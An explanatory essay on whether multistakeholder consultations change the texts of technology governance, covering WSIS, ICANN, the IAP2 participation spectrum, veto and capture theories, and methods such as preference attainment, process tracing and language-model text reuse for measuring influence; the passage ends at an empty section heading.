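# Do multistakeholder consultations change the outcome of technology governance?

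## What a multistakeholder consultation is and what it could change

In a multistakeholder consultation, a body drafting a rule or other text takes input from governments, companies, civil society, technical experts or the public. Internet organisations have worked this way for decades, and governments and international bodies now use similar processes for artificial intelligence. Some of the resulting texts are law. Many more are soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and codes that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. In every case, a drafter writes the text and chooses which comments to include. It is surprisingly hard to establish whether the comments change the final text.

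Whether consultations change outcomes matters partly because they take a lot of work. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia's industry department held a two-month consultation in 2023, received 510 written submissions and ran twelve roundtables and town halls, with about 550 attendances in total. Responding is also work. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked the public nine main questions and 52 sub-questions about openly released AI models, and most respondents answered only a few. A company with a policy department can work through such a list more easily than a volunteer group can. This is one way a consultation can be captured, meaning that it serves a narrow, usually well-resourced group at the expense of everyone else.

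Governments also cite consultation as a reason to consider a text legitimate. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and the UN General Assembly has reviewed its results every ten years since. It produced declarations and action plans, not treaties, and governments made the final decisions on all of them. In the closing text, the Tunis Agenda, they based the "requisite legitimacy" of internet governance on the full participation of all stakeholders. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments likewise welcomed the "many inputs" of companies, civil society, engineers and academics. If such inputs never change anything, the claim to legitimacy can rest only on stakeholders having been heard.

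*The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (Hofmann, 2020) argues that the multistakeholder approach is popular more for what it promises (global representation, more democratic policy-making and better results) than for what it has achieved, since most case studies report disappointing outcomes. Its main example is a survey of partnerships for sustainable development, most of which failed to produce new norms, improve the implementation of existing ones or bring in marginalised groups. Whether a comment changes a text is a different test, so the finding lowers expectations of consultations but does not settle whether they change outcomes.

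### Where the word came from

Hofmann traces multistakeholder consultation to the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers have sat together since 1919. The word "multistakeholder" dates from the 1990s, when it spread to private schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council. It reached internet governance through the World Summit on the Information Society. Kummer (2013), in *Multistakeholder Cooperation*, did not find the word in the summit's Geneva Declaration of 2003. It first appears in the accompanying action plan, in a line about web portals for indigenous peoples. It appears 18 times in the later Tunis Agenda, and within six years the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G8 had all adopted it.

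Until then, people at the summit had usually spoken of "private sector leadership". They had in mind the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998 that coordinates the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Companies that sell domain names are bound by contract to follow ICANN's policies, and its board has the final vote on them.

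Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, complained in a keynote speech, the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), that "multistakeholder" is an empty label. He argued that ICANN was new because states handed authority to people outside government, and that the new word blurred this by making everyone a stakeholder. Any organisation can invite a crowd and call the result multistakeholder. Mueller wants to know who decides, and whether the organisers are merely consulting their guests or formally sharing authority with them. Alexander Klimburg replied in CircleID's *Internet's Two Bodies* that multistakeholder practice on the internet goes back some forty years, whatever people called it. In CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, he argued that the term had served its purpose well and there was no reason to drop it.

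The quarrel over history rests on a disagreement about what counts as multistakeholder. Kummer treats openness, inclusiveness and transparency as the core, so a process qualifies if everyone can take part and be heard. By that standard, a ministry that reads every comment and changes nothing has run a multistakeholder process. Mueller would answer that this leaves out the main thing, which is who has the authority to decide. His question is the more useful starting point for finding out whether input changes texts. Governments answered it at WSIS when they agreed in Tunis that policy authority over public internet issues is "the sovereign right of States", and that governments should develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". In 2025 they reaffirmed that everybody takes part in their "respective roles".

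### Four arrangements, by who decides

The simplest arrangement is open comment on an official draft. A ministry or regulator publishes a proposal or discussion paper, anyone may respond before a deadline, and the same body then decides. Since 1946, Congress has required US agencies to publish proposed rules and give the public an opportunity to comment before the rules take effect.

In other consultations, an expert group hears comments, drafts a text and hands it to another body to adopt. Between the Geneva and Tunis summits, the UN used a Working Group on Internet Governance, with half its members from governments and half from companies, civil society and other groups. The group could not adopt anything itself, but according to Kummer, governments at Tunis kept the phrase "in their respective roles" from the definition of internet governance it had proposed. A seat in the drafting group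 may therefore bring more influence than any number of comments sent to it.

Two organisations that matter for AI have used expert groups in this way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 mostly wealthy member countries and has produced around 500 legal instruments, the vast majority not legally binding. Its member governments adopt these instruments by consensus, and they adopted its AI principles this way in 2019. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produces conventions and non-binding recommendations, including a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Its member states make the final decision at a General Conference.

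In a negotiation among governments, only the governments bargain over the text, while everyone else sends papers, speaks at hearings or watches. WSIS and its reviews are negotiations of this kind. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records that the General Assembly adopted the 2025 review by consensus despite substantive disagreements. Consensus gives each government something close to a veto, so a proposal from a company or a campaign group survives only if no delegation insists on removing it. It also encourages negotiators to weaken or blur a text until the least willing party accepts it.

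Finally, some forums adopt no binding text. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN conference, first held in 2006, where governments, companies, civil society and engineers discuss internet policy on equal terms. It produces debate and reports but no rules, so nobody has a final say over any, which makes equal participation easier. The UN General Assembly controls its mandate and made it permanent in 2025. Hofmann noted in 2020 that participants did not agree on what would count as an outcome, and that no study had yet tested the forum's impact.

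ICANN fits none of these neatly. Its formal policy process has at least 15 steps, including reports and public comment periods, but Hofmann stresses that the board makes the decision, on advice from an influential staff. The bylaws, however, limit the board's freedom to refuse a policy. The council that handles policy for general domain names, such as those ending in .com, sends its recommendations to the board. If a supermajority of the council supports a recommendation, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board finds that it is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If support on the council is weaker, a simple majority of the board is enough to refuse. So people outside the board can come close to deciding a policy if enough of them agree on the council, but filing a comment doesn't give anyone that power.

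### How much an organiser promises

What a decision-maker owes the people it hears is a separate question from who decides. The usual measure of that obligation is a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run these processes. The version in IAP2 (2018) has five levels, each with a goal and a promise to the public.

| Level | What the public does | What the organiser promises |
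|---|---|---|
| Inform | Receives balanced information | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Comments on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Works with the organiser throughout | To reflect concerns directly in the options, and report back |
| Collaborate | Helps to develop the options and pick the preferred one | To build advice into the decision as far as possible |
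| Empower | Decides | To carry out what the public decides |

The "consult" level does not oblige the organiser to change the text. A regulator can read every comment, reject them all, explain why, and still keep its promise. The organiser first makes a commitment about the content of the options at the "involve" level, and it hands over the decision only at "empower".

Open comment on a draft is consultation in exactly this sense. Members of an expert group are at "collaborate", while the people who write in to it are at "consult". Observers at an intergovernmental negotiation may get no further than "inform" on the most important days. ICANN offers something near "collaborate" to those who sit on its policy bodies, but not "empower", because the board can still reject their recommendations. The scale assumes there is a decision to influence, so it hardly applies to the IGF, which makes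 none.

The scale describes what organisers promise, and they can break those promises. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* notes that the scale shows participation only at its most constructive. Aaronson and Moreno used the scale to grade what governments had done, adding two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". They judged that all three countries reached "acknowledge" but none reached "responsive".

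The Colombian case shows how little evidence there can be of whether a consultation changed a policy. The science ministry opened its draft AI roadmap for comment on 29 January 2024, closed the consultation on 6 February with 73 responses and published the final version six days later. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. They found that the draft's structure and content were still in place, and saw no indication of what the comments had changed. This breaks the promise to report back, but it does not quite prove that the comments changed none of the wording.

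Their verdict on Australia looks harsh given their own account. The government published a response that matched public concerns to measures, and officials explained how the feedback had shaped a temporary expert group on AI guardrails. But it is hard to say whether ministers would have set up such a group anyway.

IAP2 is revising the scale and consulted on the proposals until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026) describes the recommendations, which still needed IAP2's approval. "Inform" would no longer count as a level of participation, on the reasoning that one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. "Consult" would become "providing input", partly because the old word carries legal weight in many countries. Organisers would have to state how much influence the public has and what they commit to in return.

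### What could change

"Changing the outcome" can mean several things, and a consultation may manage one without the others.

A consultation may change the wording of what governments agree. When governments at Tunis listed who should be involved in managing the internet, they named governments, the private sector, civil society and international organisations. The corresponding 2025 list adds the technical and academic communities. Engineers had been asking for their own category since the early days of the IGF, and the addition acknowledges them but doesn't give them a vote.

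A consultation may change the substantive obligations, meaning who must do what, by when, and with what exceptions. Mueller describes a US cybersecurity law that would at first have required the organisations running the domain name system to report security incidents to the government. ICANN asked for an exemption, and the authorities apparently received the request favourably. An exemption can be a single line in a long rule, but it frees the organisations it covers from the obligation.

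A consultation may also change the decision itself, leading the body to pick another option, postpone the text or drop it. This is the largest effect a consultation can have, but it often leaves no new wording to compare, so the evidence has to come from outside the text.

A consultation can also have two effects besides changing the text. It can shape the later agenda by putting a problem in front of people who will write rules about it some years later. This is most of what the IGF could hope to do, and in 2025 the General Assembly called on UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account in their work. A consultation can also affect how legitimate people think the result is. Expectations are low to begin with. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed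 in a public consultation.

Whether consultation changes the outcome of technology governance is mainly a question about wording, obligations and decisions. The later agenda has too many other causes for anyone to credit it to one round of comments with much confidence, and people may accept a rule more readily after a hearing that changed nothing in it. For wording, obligations and decisions, researchers can at least aim to compare the final text or decision with the counterfactual, which is what it would have been without the consultation. Nobody observes the counterfactual directly, and methods of measuring influence differ mostly in how they try to estimate it.

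## Theories of why consultation should or should not move a text

Any estimate of what a text would have said without consultation depends on a theory of why drafters respond to comments. Four common theories lead to different expectations about when a text changes, what changes and who gets their way.

### Four accounts of what comments do

One theory is that consultation changes a text by giving drafters knowledge they lack. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) sets out this argument for bodies such as the UN. These bodies face complex problems and often lack expert or local knowledge, and disputes over who gains and who loses can keep individual governments from supplying it. Scientists, companies and campaign groups can provide it instead. If this is why comments matter, drafters should respond to the new information in a comment,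 not to how many people sent it. An engineer who shows that a reporting deadline is impossible to meet should have more effect on the text than ten thousand copies of the same letter. Evidence that drafters regularly ignored corrections of fact would count against this theory.

A more hopeful theory is that people change their minds when they hear good arguments. Hofmann finds this idea behind much writing on multistakeholder processes and calls it "nearly Habermasian", after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied legitimacy to free argument among equals. In the right setting, participants are supposed to put their interests aside, listen, and adjust their views until they agree. The theory requires persuasion, so a bargain in which each side gives something up without being convinced doesn't support it. Written comment periods don't test it well either, because commenters seldom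 have to answer one another. Time is short even in face-to-face meetings. Polat, whose *Constitutions of international organisations* covers more than 110 such bodies, observes that many of their rules provide for deliberation but also limit the time for it.

Sceptics think organisers consult to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Cammaerts and Carpentier (2005), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Full Participation in a Global Context*, studied civil society's part in the Geneva phase of WSIS. They argue that international organisations can no longer draw enough legitimacy from their member governments, so they look to companies and civil society for more. Krisch (2013) sees something similar in international law, where consultation partly makes up for the limited role of state consent. Cammaerts and Carpentier borrow the term "pseudo-participation" for a process that gives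 people the feeling of taking part without the means to do so. They also use the political theorist Carole Pateman's distinction between partial participation, in which the parties influence one another but one of them keeps the final decision, and full participation, in which every member has equal power over the outcome.

Most consultations are partial in Pateman's sense, which still leaves room for influence. Sceptics predict that organisers will concede acknowledgements and general phrases but leave obligations alone. Internet Policy Review's *Moving multistakeholderism forward*, a commentary on the 2014 NETmundial meeting in São Paulo, warns that participation can "whitewash" outcomes that would otherwise lack legitimacy. But a consultation that visibly changes nothing convinces few people, so an organiser who wants approval may have to make substantive concessions.

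The last account is about who finds it worthwhile to take part. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explains why large groups with a shared interest often fail to pursue it. Each member benefits from a success whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify the effort. Olson cites figures for 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers number in the millions and seldom organise. But Olson limited the claim to particular industries on questions especially important to them. They won tax loopholes and favourable tariffs, while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation.

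Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators simply wanted to protect the roads.

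Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing is weaker, and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. One case does fit his expectation that organised opponents would weaken, delay or prevent a measure. Livestock farmers are a well-defined set of customers for vets, and states with many livestock were later to license vets. Neither Olson nor Stigler was writing about comment periods, but applied there, their arguments imply that compact industries should win narrow exemptions whose costs are spread thinly across everyone else, and should do worse when another organised group objects.

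### What a veto does to a text

All four accounts concern the drafter, but in many negotiations the drafter needs other people's consent. Weakening or blurring a text to get that consent is called lowest-common-denominator drafting. The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the idea as the "law of the least ambitious program", which says that where all significant parties must agree, they will adopt only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, examines when the law holds. A small model shows how the law works.

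Suppose obligations run from 0, the status quo, to 10. Five parties want texts at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and each accepts any text at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is. The party at 2 is two steps from the status quo, so it accepts anything up to two steps above its ideal, at 4. Likewise, the party at 4 accepts anything up to 8, and the other three accept anything on the scale.

If all five parties must agree, the text can go no higher than 4, because the party at 2 refuses anything above that. Everyone prefers 2 to anything below it, so the text can end up anywhere from 2 to 4, depending on who writes the draft and how hard each side bargains. If a sixth party with its own veto joins and wants 1, it refuses anything above 2, so the cap falls to 2. If it wants 7 or 10, the cap stays at 4, because the party at 2 still refuses anything higher.

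Under majority rule, the five original parties can pass a text at 6, the median position, because those at 4, 6, 8 and 9 prefer it to the status quo. No other text can beat it, since the parties at 6, 8 and 9 prefer it to anything weaker, and those at 2, 4 and 6 prefer it to anything stronger.

So a newcomer at 1 who can speak but cannot block leaves the cap where it was. In this model, the decision rule produces weak texts, and broader input does not by itself weaken them. It may not help much either, if one government can strike out whatever the newcomers contribute. Sommerer and colleagues tested something close to this on 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011. Giving outside groups more access had no clear effect by itself on the growth in an organisation's decisions, but it had a positive effect where majority voting was more extensive. They counted decisions but did not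 measure how demanding they were. Koenig and Slapin (2006) come closer to measuring content. They found that the convention that drafted a constitution for the EU worked by "qualified consensus", which is less than unanimity, and made institutional changes that earlier conferences under a unanimity rule had failed to make.

The veto model applies more often than formal rules suggest. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus accounted for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those used in practice.

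Another assumption of the model is that failure to agree leaves everyone with no obligations. When governments revise a text that stays in force if talks fail, a veto can also protect it from being weakened. If the text already stands at 4, the party at 2 will block anything stronger, and any of the others can block anything weaker. Hovi and Sprinz describe a case from 1996–97, when the United Kingdom proposed limits on the powers of the EU's Court of Justice and failed because the proposals needed unanimous support. The same logic may apply to a consensus review of older commitments, such as the UN's 2025 review of WSIS.

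### Two ways round the cap

Negotiators can agree on vague wording such as "appropriate measures" because each side can read it as close to its own position. Tsebelis (2013), in *Bridging Qualified Majority and Unanimity Decision-Making in the EU*, looked for this in amendments to seven EU bills from the late 1990s. For three of the bills, ministers could accept the European Commission's proposal by a qualified majority but needed unanimity to change it. For the other four, they needed the same level of support either way. Tsebelis counted an amendment as loosening the text if it added conditions, dropped goals or means, or postponed the start. In the milk bill, the Commission had proposed ceilings, rising in steps from 2000, on payments to farmers. The final act kept only the highest ceiling, postponed it until 2005 and dropped the definition of permanent pasture.

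Among significant amendments that the final acts did not ignore, 52% loosened the text where ministers had to build unanimity, compared with 40% elsewhere. The gap fits the theory, but all three unanimity bills were about farming, so the subject may explain part of it. The 40% also means that lawmakers often loosen texts even when they don't need to turn a majority into unanimity.

This qualifies the conclusion about breadth. A drafter who wants many groups to feel heard can add a loose phrase for each of them, even if none of them has a veto. More input could make the wording vaguer without changing the cap on obligations, so it makes sense to judge a text's precision separately from how much it demands.

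The other way for a group without a veto to change the text is to persuade a party that has one. A company that wants 1 cannot block anything, but if it persuades any one of the five parties to adopt its position, the cap under unanimity falls from 4 to 2. A campaigner who wants 9 has a harder job, because winning over the parties at 4, 6 and 8 does not raise the cap while the party at 2 stays where it is. The campaigner has to move that party, and shifting it from 2 to 3 would raise the cap to 6.

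Such a shift happened in the 1980s, when the United Kingdom was the least willing party to an EU directive on pollution from large combustion plants. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's former allies until it stood alone, and it then gave way. Opponents still have the advantage, because they can choose which government to approach. Wider participation can therefore weaken a text indirectly, by bringing in more people who might find a willing veto holder. Majority rule limits this effect. If one of the five parties moved to 1, the median would fall from 6 to 4 at most.

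### Three routes to capture

Capture occurs when a process serves a narrow group at the expense of the rest. Unlike lowest-common-denominator drafting, it can produce a strong text. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new rivals out, and established firms may welcome strict rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture more tightly. Policy must shift repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of the movement. They criticise Stigler for inferring a rule's purpose from its effects, since almost any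 rule leaves somebody better off. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. Intent is hard to prove, and they accept that their standard may miss real cases.

One way a narrow group can capture a consultation is by turning up more than others do, as companies with policy staff can. An organiser can counter this by paying for others' travel or reserving seats for them.

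Equal attendance does not help much if one side holds most of the information. A regulator may depend on companies for cost figures or for an explanation of how their systems work, with no easy way to check either. Stigler pointed out that the public has little reason to study a policy that costs each person a small amount. This kind of influence is easy to confuse with the innocent exchange of information in the first account, because in both the drafter changes a technical provision after hearing from an expert. The difference depends on whether the expert's information was accurate and complete, and whether the change served the rule's purpose.

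Some participants also have private access to officials outside the open process. Olson noted that a single large firm with its own political interest is a "group of one", which has no free riders to worry about and can hire former officials and retired members of Congress to make its case. Balanced panels and careful replies to comments do not limit this private influence. If a private meeting leads to a change in the text, the public file may contain no matching request, so lobbying records matter when tracing changes to a text such as the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

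Several of these mechanisms can operate in a single consultation. It is rarely possible to tell them apart by timing alone, but it can be possible when the type of change and who got what they asked for are also known.

| Account | When the text should change | What should change | Whose requests should succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Early, while options are open | Definitions, deadlines and technical details | People with facts the drafter lacked, however few they are |
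| Deliberation | After participants have answered one another | Disputed substance, as positions move | People whose arguments persuade opponents, whatever their resources |
| Legitimation | Late, after the main decisions | Acknowledgements and general wording | Groups whose approval the organiser needs |
| Organised interests | At any stage, including after comments close | Exemptions and narrow obligations | Compact, well-funded groups, unless another organised group objects |

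## How influence on a text is measured

Suppose a trade association asks a ministry to extend a reporting deadline from 24 hours to 72, and the final rule says 72 hours. The association may have persuaded the ministry, officials may already have decided that 24 hours was too short, or another department may have insisted on the change. The submission and the final rule would look the same in each case. To know whether the request mattered, a researcher has to estimate what the rule would have said without it.

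Political scientists distinguish success from influence. A group succeeds if the final text is close to what it wanted, and it has influence if it helped bring that about. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, point out that researchers cannot measure influence directly. They have to infer it, either by relating a group's success to its resources and tactics or by working out what would have happened without the group. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three methods: preference attainment, attributed influence and process tracing. Text reuse is a fourth, and language models have recently extended what it can do.

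Most of this research measures whether a particular group had influence, which is slightly different from whether a consultation did. If 500 people respond to a consultation by reporting the same error and the drafter corrects it, the consultation changed the text, but no single person did, because the other 499 reports would have been enough. A company that persuades a minister in a private meeting also has influence, but not through the consultation.

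### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures how close the final text is to what each participant asked for. The researcher picks an issue on which positions have a natural order, such as how strict a duty should be, then places the draft, the final text and each group's preferred text on one scale and uses the distances as scores. The method requires only the draft, the final text and a reliable statement of what each group wanted.

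For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the draft might be at 40 and the final text at 55, while three groups want 80, 55 and 20.

| Group wants | Distance from draft | Distance from final text | Change | Effect of the consultation if the text was heading for 60 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 25 | 15 closer | 5 further away |
| 55 | 15 | 0 | 15 closer | 5 closer |
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 15 further away | 5 closer |

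The group that wanted 55 gets a perfect score, and would have got the same score if it had never submitted anything. The group at 80 is also 15 points better off, but one can't tell from the numbers whether it moved the text upwards or wanted more of what the drafter was already planning.

The last column covers the case where the minister had privately settled on 60 before any comments arrived. In that case the consultation lowered the text by 5 points, and the group at 20, apparently the only loser, did better than it would have without it. Dür calls this problem "counteractive lobbying", in which a group works to prevent something worse and appears to have failed. Copenhagen Business School's *New research shows confirms canonical theory of how lobbying groups compete* describes an attempt to estimate how much one side's lobbying reduces the other side's success.

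Results also depend on whether researchers calculate influence as a difference or as a fraction. The groups at 80 and 55 both gained 15 points, which closed the whole gap for the group at 55 but only 37.5% of the gap for the group at 80. When Bernhagen and colleagues calculated one of their measures both ways, the two versions correlated at only 0.54.

They found that assessments of success changed once they took account of the reversion point, meaning the rule that applies if nobody adopts a new text. Suppose a new rule at 55 replaces an older one at 90. The group at 20 has gained 35 points and the group at 80 has lost 15, even though the new rule is closer to the second group's position.

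Placing hundreds of groups on a scale by hand is slow. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed estimating their positions from word counts instead, using a statistical model called Wordfish. It predicts how often each word occurs in each document:

expected count = exp(a + b + c × p)

The term a allows for the length of the document and b for how common the word is. The weight c measures how strongly the word separates one side from the other, and p is the document's position on the scale. The program estimates all of these from the word counts alone. If industry submissions keep using "burden" and health charities keep using "harm", the two words will tend to get opposite weights. A final text that uses "burden" more often than the draft did will then appear to have moved towards industry. Vasilescu (2018) mentions a real case, in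 which text analysis showed EU tobacco legislation shifting progressively from the language of public-health submissions towards the industry's.

Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, applied text analysis to European Commission consultations involving 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. A group's success depended on the relative size of its coalition and the salience of the issue, while its own characteristics had no systematic effect. This counts against the simplest idea of capture, that participants win because they are rich. But success does not prove influence, since a coalition may be large because it formed around a position that officials already favoured.

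Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, object that papers sent by interest groups to the European Commission often don't fit the method's assumptions. Word counts could mislead because "we support mandatory audits" and "we oppose mandatory audits" differ by one word, while a shipping company and a hospital use different vocabularies even when they agree. Klüver (2015) replied that none of the objections prevents researchers from using the method successfully. *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* takes a middle position, examining the conditions under which the model works.

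*Estimating Interest Groups' Policy Positions through Content Analysis* (Bunea and Ibenskas, 2016), a later comparison with human coding, argues that the choice of method should depend on the research question and the documents. Human coding is probably safer for a consultation with a few dozen long submissions.

According to Dür, a big advantage of preference attainment is that the score can reflect influence that no document records, because secret lobbying affects the outcome like any other lobbying. But the score also includes coincidences, so Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. Some researchers hope that coincidences cancel out over many cases, which they will if they are random. If large companies and powerful governments usually want the same things, adding more cases repeats the error.

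One variant compares participants two at a time. The one whose position was closer to the final text scores 1 and the other scores 0, or each scores a half if they tie. In the example above, the group at 55 scores 2, the group at 80 scores 1 and the group at 20 scores 0. The researcher then has to judge whether each win came from the group's own influence or from something else, such as a powerful ally.

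Comparing every pair of participants quickly becomes a lot of work, because n participants make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 510 submissions to Australia's AI consultation would make 129,795. The method also underrates the influence of participants with extreme positions. Dür suspects that this is why an analysis of the 1992 UN climate convention rated the United States as much less influential than the EU and Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil exporters.

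### Attributed influence

A researcher can also ask people who they think had influence. Dür calls this method "attributed influence", a term taken from a 1955 article by the political scientist James March. The researcher lists the participants and asks them to rate their own influence, one another's, or both. Some surveys ask outside experts instead. Surveys can reach many organisations at once. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) drew on a survey of more than 400 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) involved in five international bodies.

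Asking participants or outside experts to judge influence is the simplest method, and respondents can take every route to influence into account, including private ones. But participants have reasons to distort their answers. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against it. On EU trade policy, NGOs complained that they had little influence and business had a great deal, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse. Outside experts have less at stake, but they may rely on common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful, or repeat earlier studies.

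Survey answers measure perceptions of influence and seldom identify what changed in the text. A respondent who rates engineers as "very influential" hasn't said which clause the engineers altered. Showing respondents a particular change and asking who was behind it would be more useful, though they would still be tempted to exaggerate.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher follows a change step by step through documents and interviews. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it sent and to whom, how the drafter reacted and when the wording changed, then tries to rule out other explanations. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company leaders, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles argued that the Round Table had influence because it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their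 decisions, and the timing of its activities fit.

*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) counts NGOs as having influence when they intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) applies a later version of Betsill and Corell's framework, with five indicators, to UN climate talks. Three indicators concern the negotiations: how people understand the issue, what gets onto the agenda, and what positions key participants take. The other two concern the procedural and substantive content of the outcome.

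Influence is "high" if the researcher can link the NGOs' participation to both the negotiations and the outcome, and "medium" if the NGOs shaped only the negotiations. It is "low" if the NGOs tried to exert influence but succeeded on none of the indicators, so "low influence" can mean none at all.

*A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the framework to the UN desertification convention and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A later book, *NGO Diplomacy*, extended it to talks on biosafety, whaling and forests. The book explains differences in influence partly by whether NGOs had allies among key states, as one would expect from the veto model.

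Good process tracing takes a lot of evidence. Rietig observed 84 meetings and briefings between 2009 and 2011, interviewed 21 government representatives and 13 academics, and surveyed 36 academics. Few researchers can gather that much evidence for more than a handful of cases, and researchers tend to choose decisions that caused public controversy.

Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence. If lobbyists met officials behind closed doors, the evidence has a gap, and a strict researcher may conclude that the lobbyists had no influence. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them.

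Researchers can also disagree about what counts as influential. The Oil Companies International Maritime Forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not create the fund, and it passed decisions up to the international level, as the forum wanted. But the case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees because the forum got what it wanted. This seems right, since whether a compensation fund exists is a substantive question, even if the clause is technical.

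### Text reuse

Text reuse means that wording from a submission reappears in a later draft or the final text. To find it, the researcher first removes from the submission anything quoted from the existing draft, along with stock phrases such as "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The researcher then searches the passages added to the later version for matching strings and checks that the submission came first. This requires dated, searchable drafts and submissions.

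A long, unusual phrase that appears in both a comment and the final text is good evidence of a connection, but the drafter and the commenter may both have copied it from an older document, such as a UN resolution. Searching for copied text also misses ideas that the drafter adopted in different words, and requests to delete a clause, since a deletion leaves no words to match. Participants with lawyers are more likely to submit ready-made clauses, so counting copied text can overstate their share of the influence.

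Language models can match meaning as well as wording. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used them on a large collection of US federal rules and public comments. Their models split the rules into provisions and the comments into claims. A search program retrieved similar pairs, a trained classifier scored them, and a language model judged the plausible ones. The model then labeled how the agency treated each matched claim: it adopted the claim's wording, responded to its substance in other words, addressed only the same topic, or rejected it.

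A 2017 proceeding on net neutrality provided an unusually good test because the Federal Communications Commission had cited individual comments by number in its responses. The system recovered 88% of about 1,200 matches that an earlier study had found from those citations. In a separate blind review, people confirmed 80% of the labels for direct uptake of wording, or 86% if they counted close paraphrases. The roughly 20% error rate on the stricter test matters if a conclusion rests on a handful of clauses.

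Accuracy also varied between agencies. Spangher and colleagues report the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the classifier misses true matches or reports false ones. The score was 0.69 overall, before the language model's final check. It was between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, but below 0.1 at six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. Those six each had only 1 to 25 true matches in the test data, so their low scores are uncertain. Still, an apparent difference in how two agencies respond to comments could be partly due to the classifier working better on one than the other.

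All these checks test whether a comment matches a rule. Better matching lets researchers study far more comments, but a match doesn't show that the comment changed the rule, because the agency may have been planning the provision anyway.

### When a powerful government wanted the same thing

Suppose participants in a consultation make 100 requests and the drafter adopts 30, including 20 that a powerful government also demanded. If the government would have got all 20 without the consultation, the consultation explains only the other 10. If the comments had already persuaded the drafter and the government's demands made no difference, the consultation explains all 30. The number of requests adopted because of the consultation therefore lies between 10 and 30, so a reported success rate of 30% could be three times the true rate.

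Even the minimum of 10 is right only if there is no rival explanation besides the government. If the drafter had already planned to make 4 of those 10 changes, the minimum falls to 6.

If only 6 of the 30 adopted requests alter an obligation, and the rest add acknowledgements or tidy the wording, the consultation explains at most 6 substantive changes. It may explain none, because all 6 could be among the 20 that the government demanded. In that case, an organiser could truthfully announce that it had accepted 30 requests from the public, even though the consultation had changed nobody's duties.

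Process tracing can narrow the range of estimates. If the government made its demand before the consultation opened, the comments probably had little influence on it. But if the government took up the demand after a campaign group sent it a proposal, attributing the demand entirely to the government understates the group's influence.

Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. One established combination compares participants' accounts of their own influence with other key players' accounts and the researcher's process tracing. There is no agreed rule for interpreting conflicting results.

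### What can distort the results

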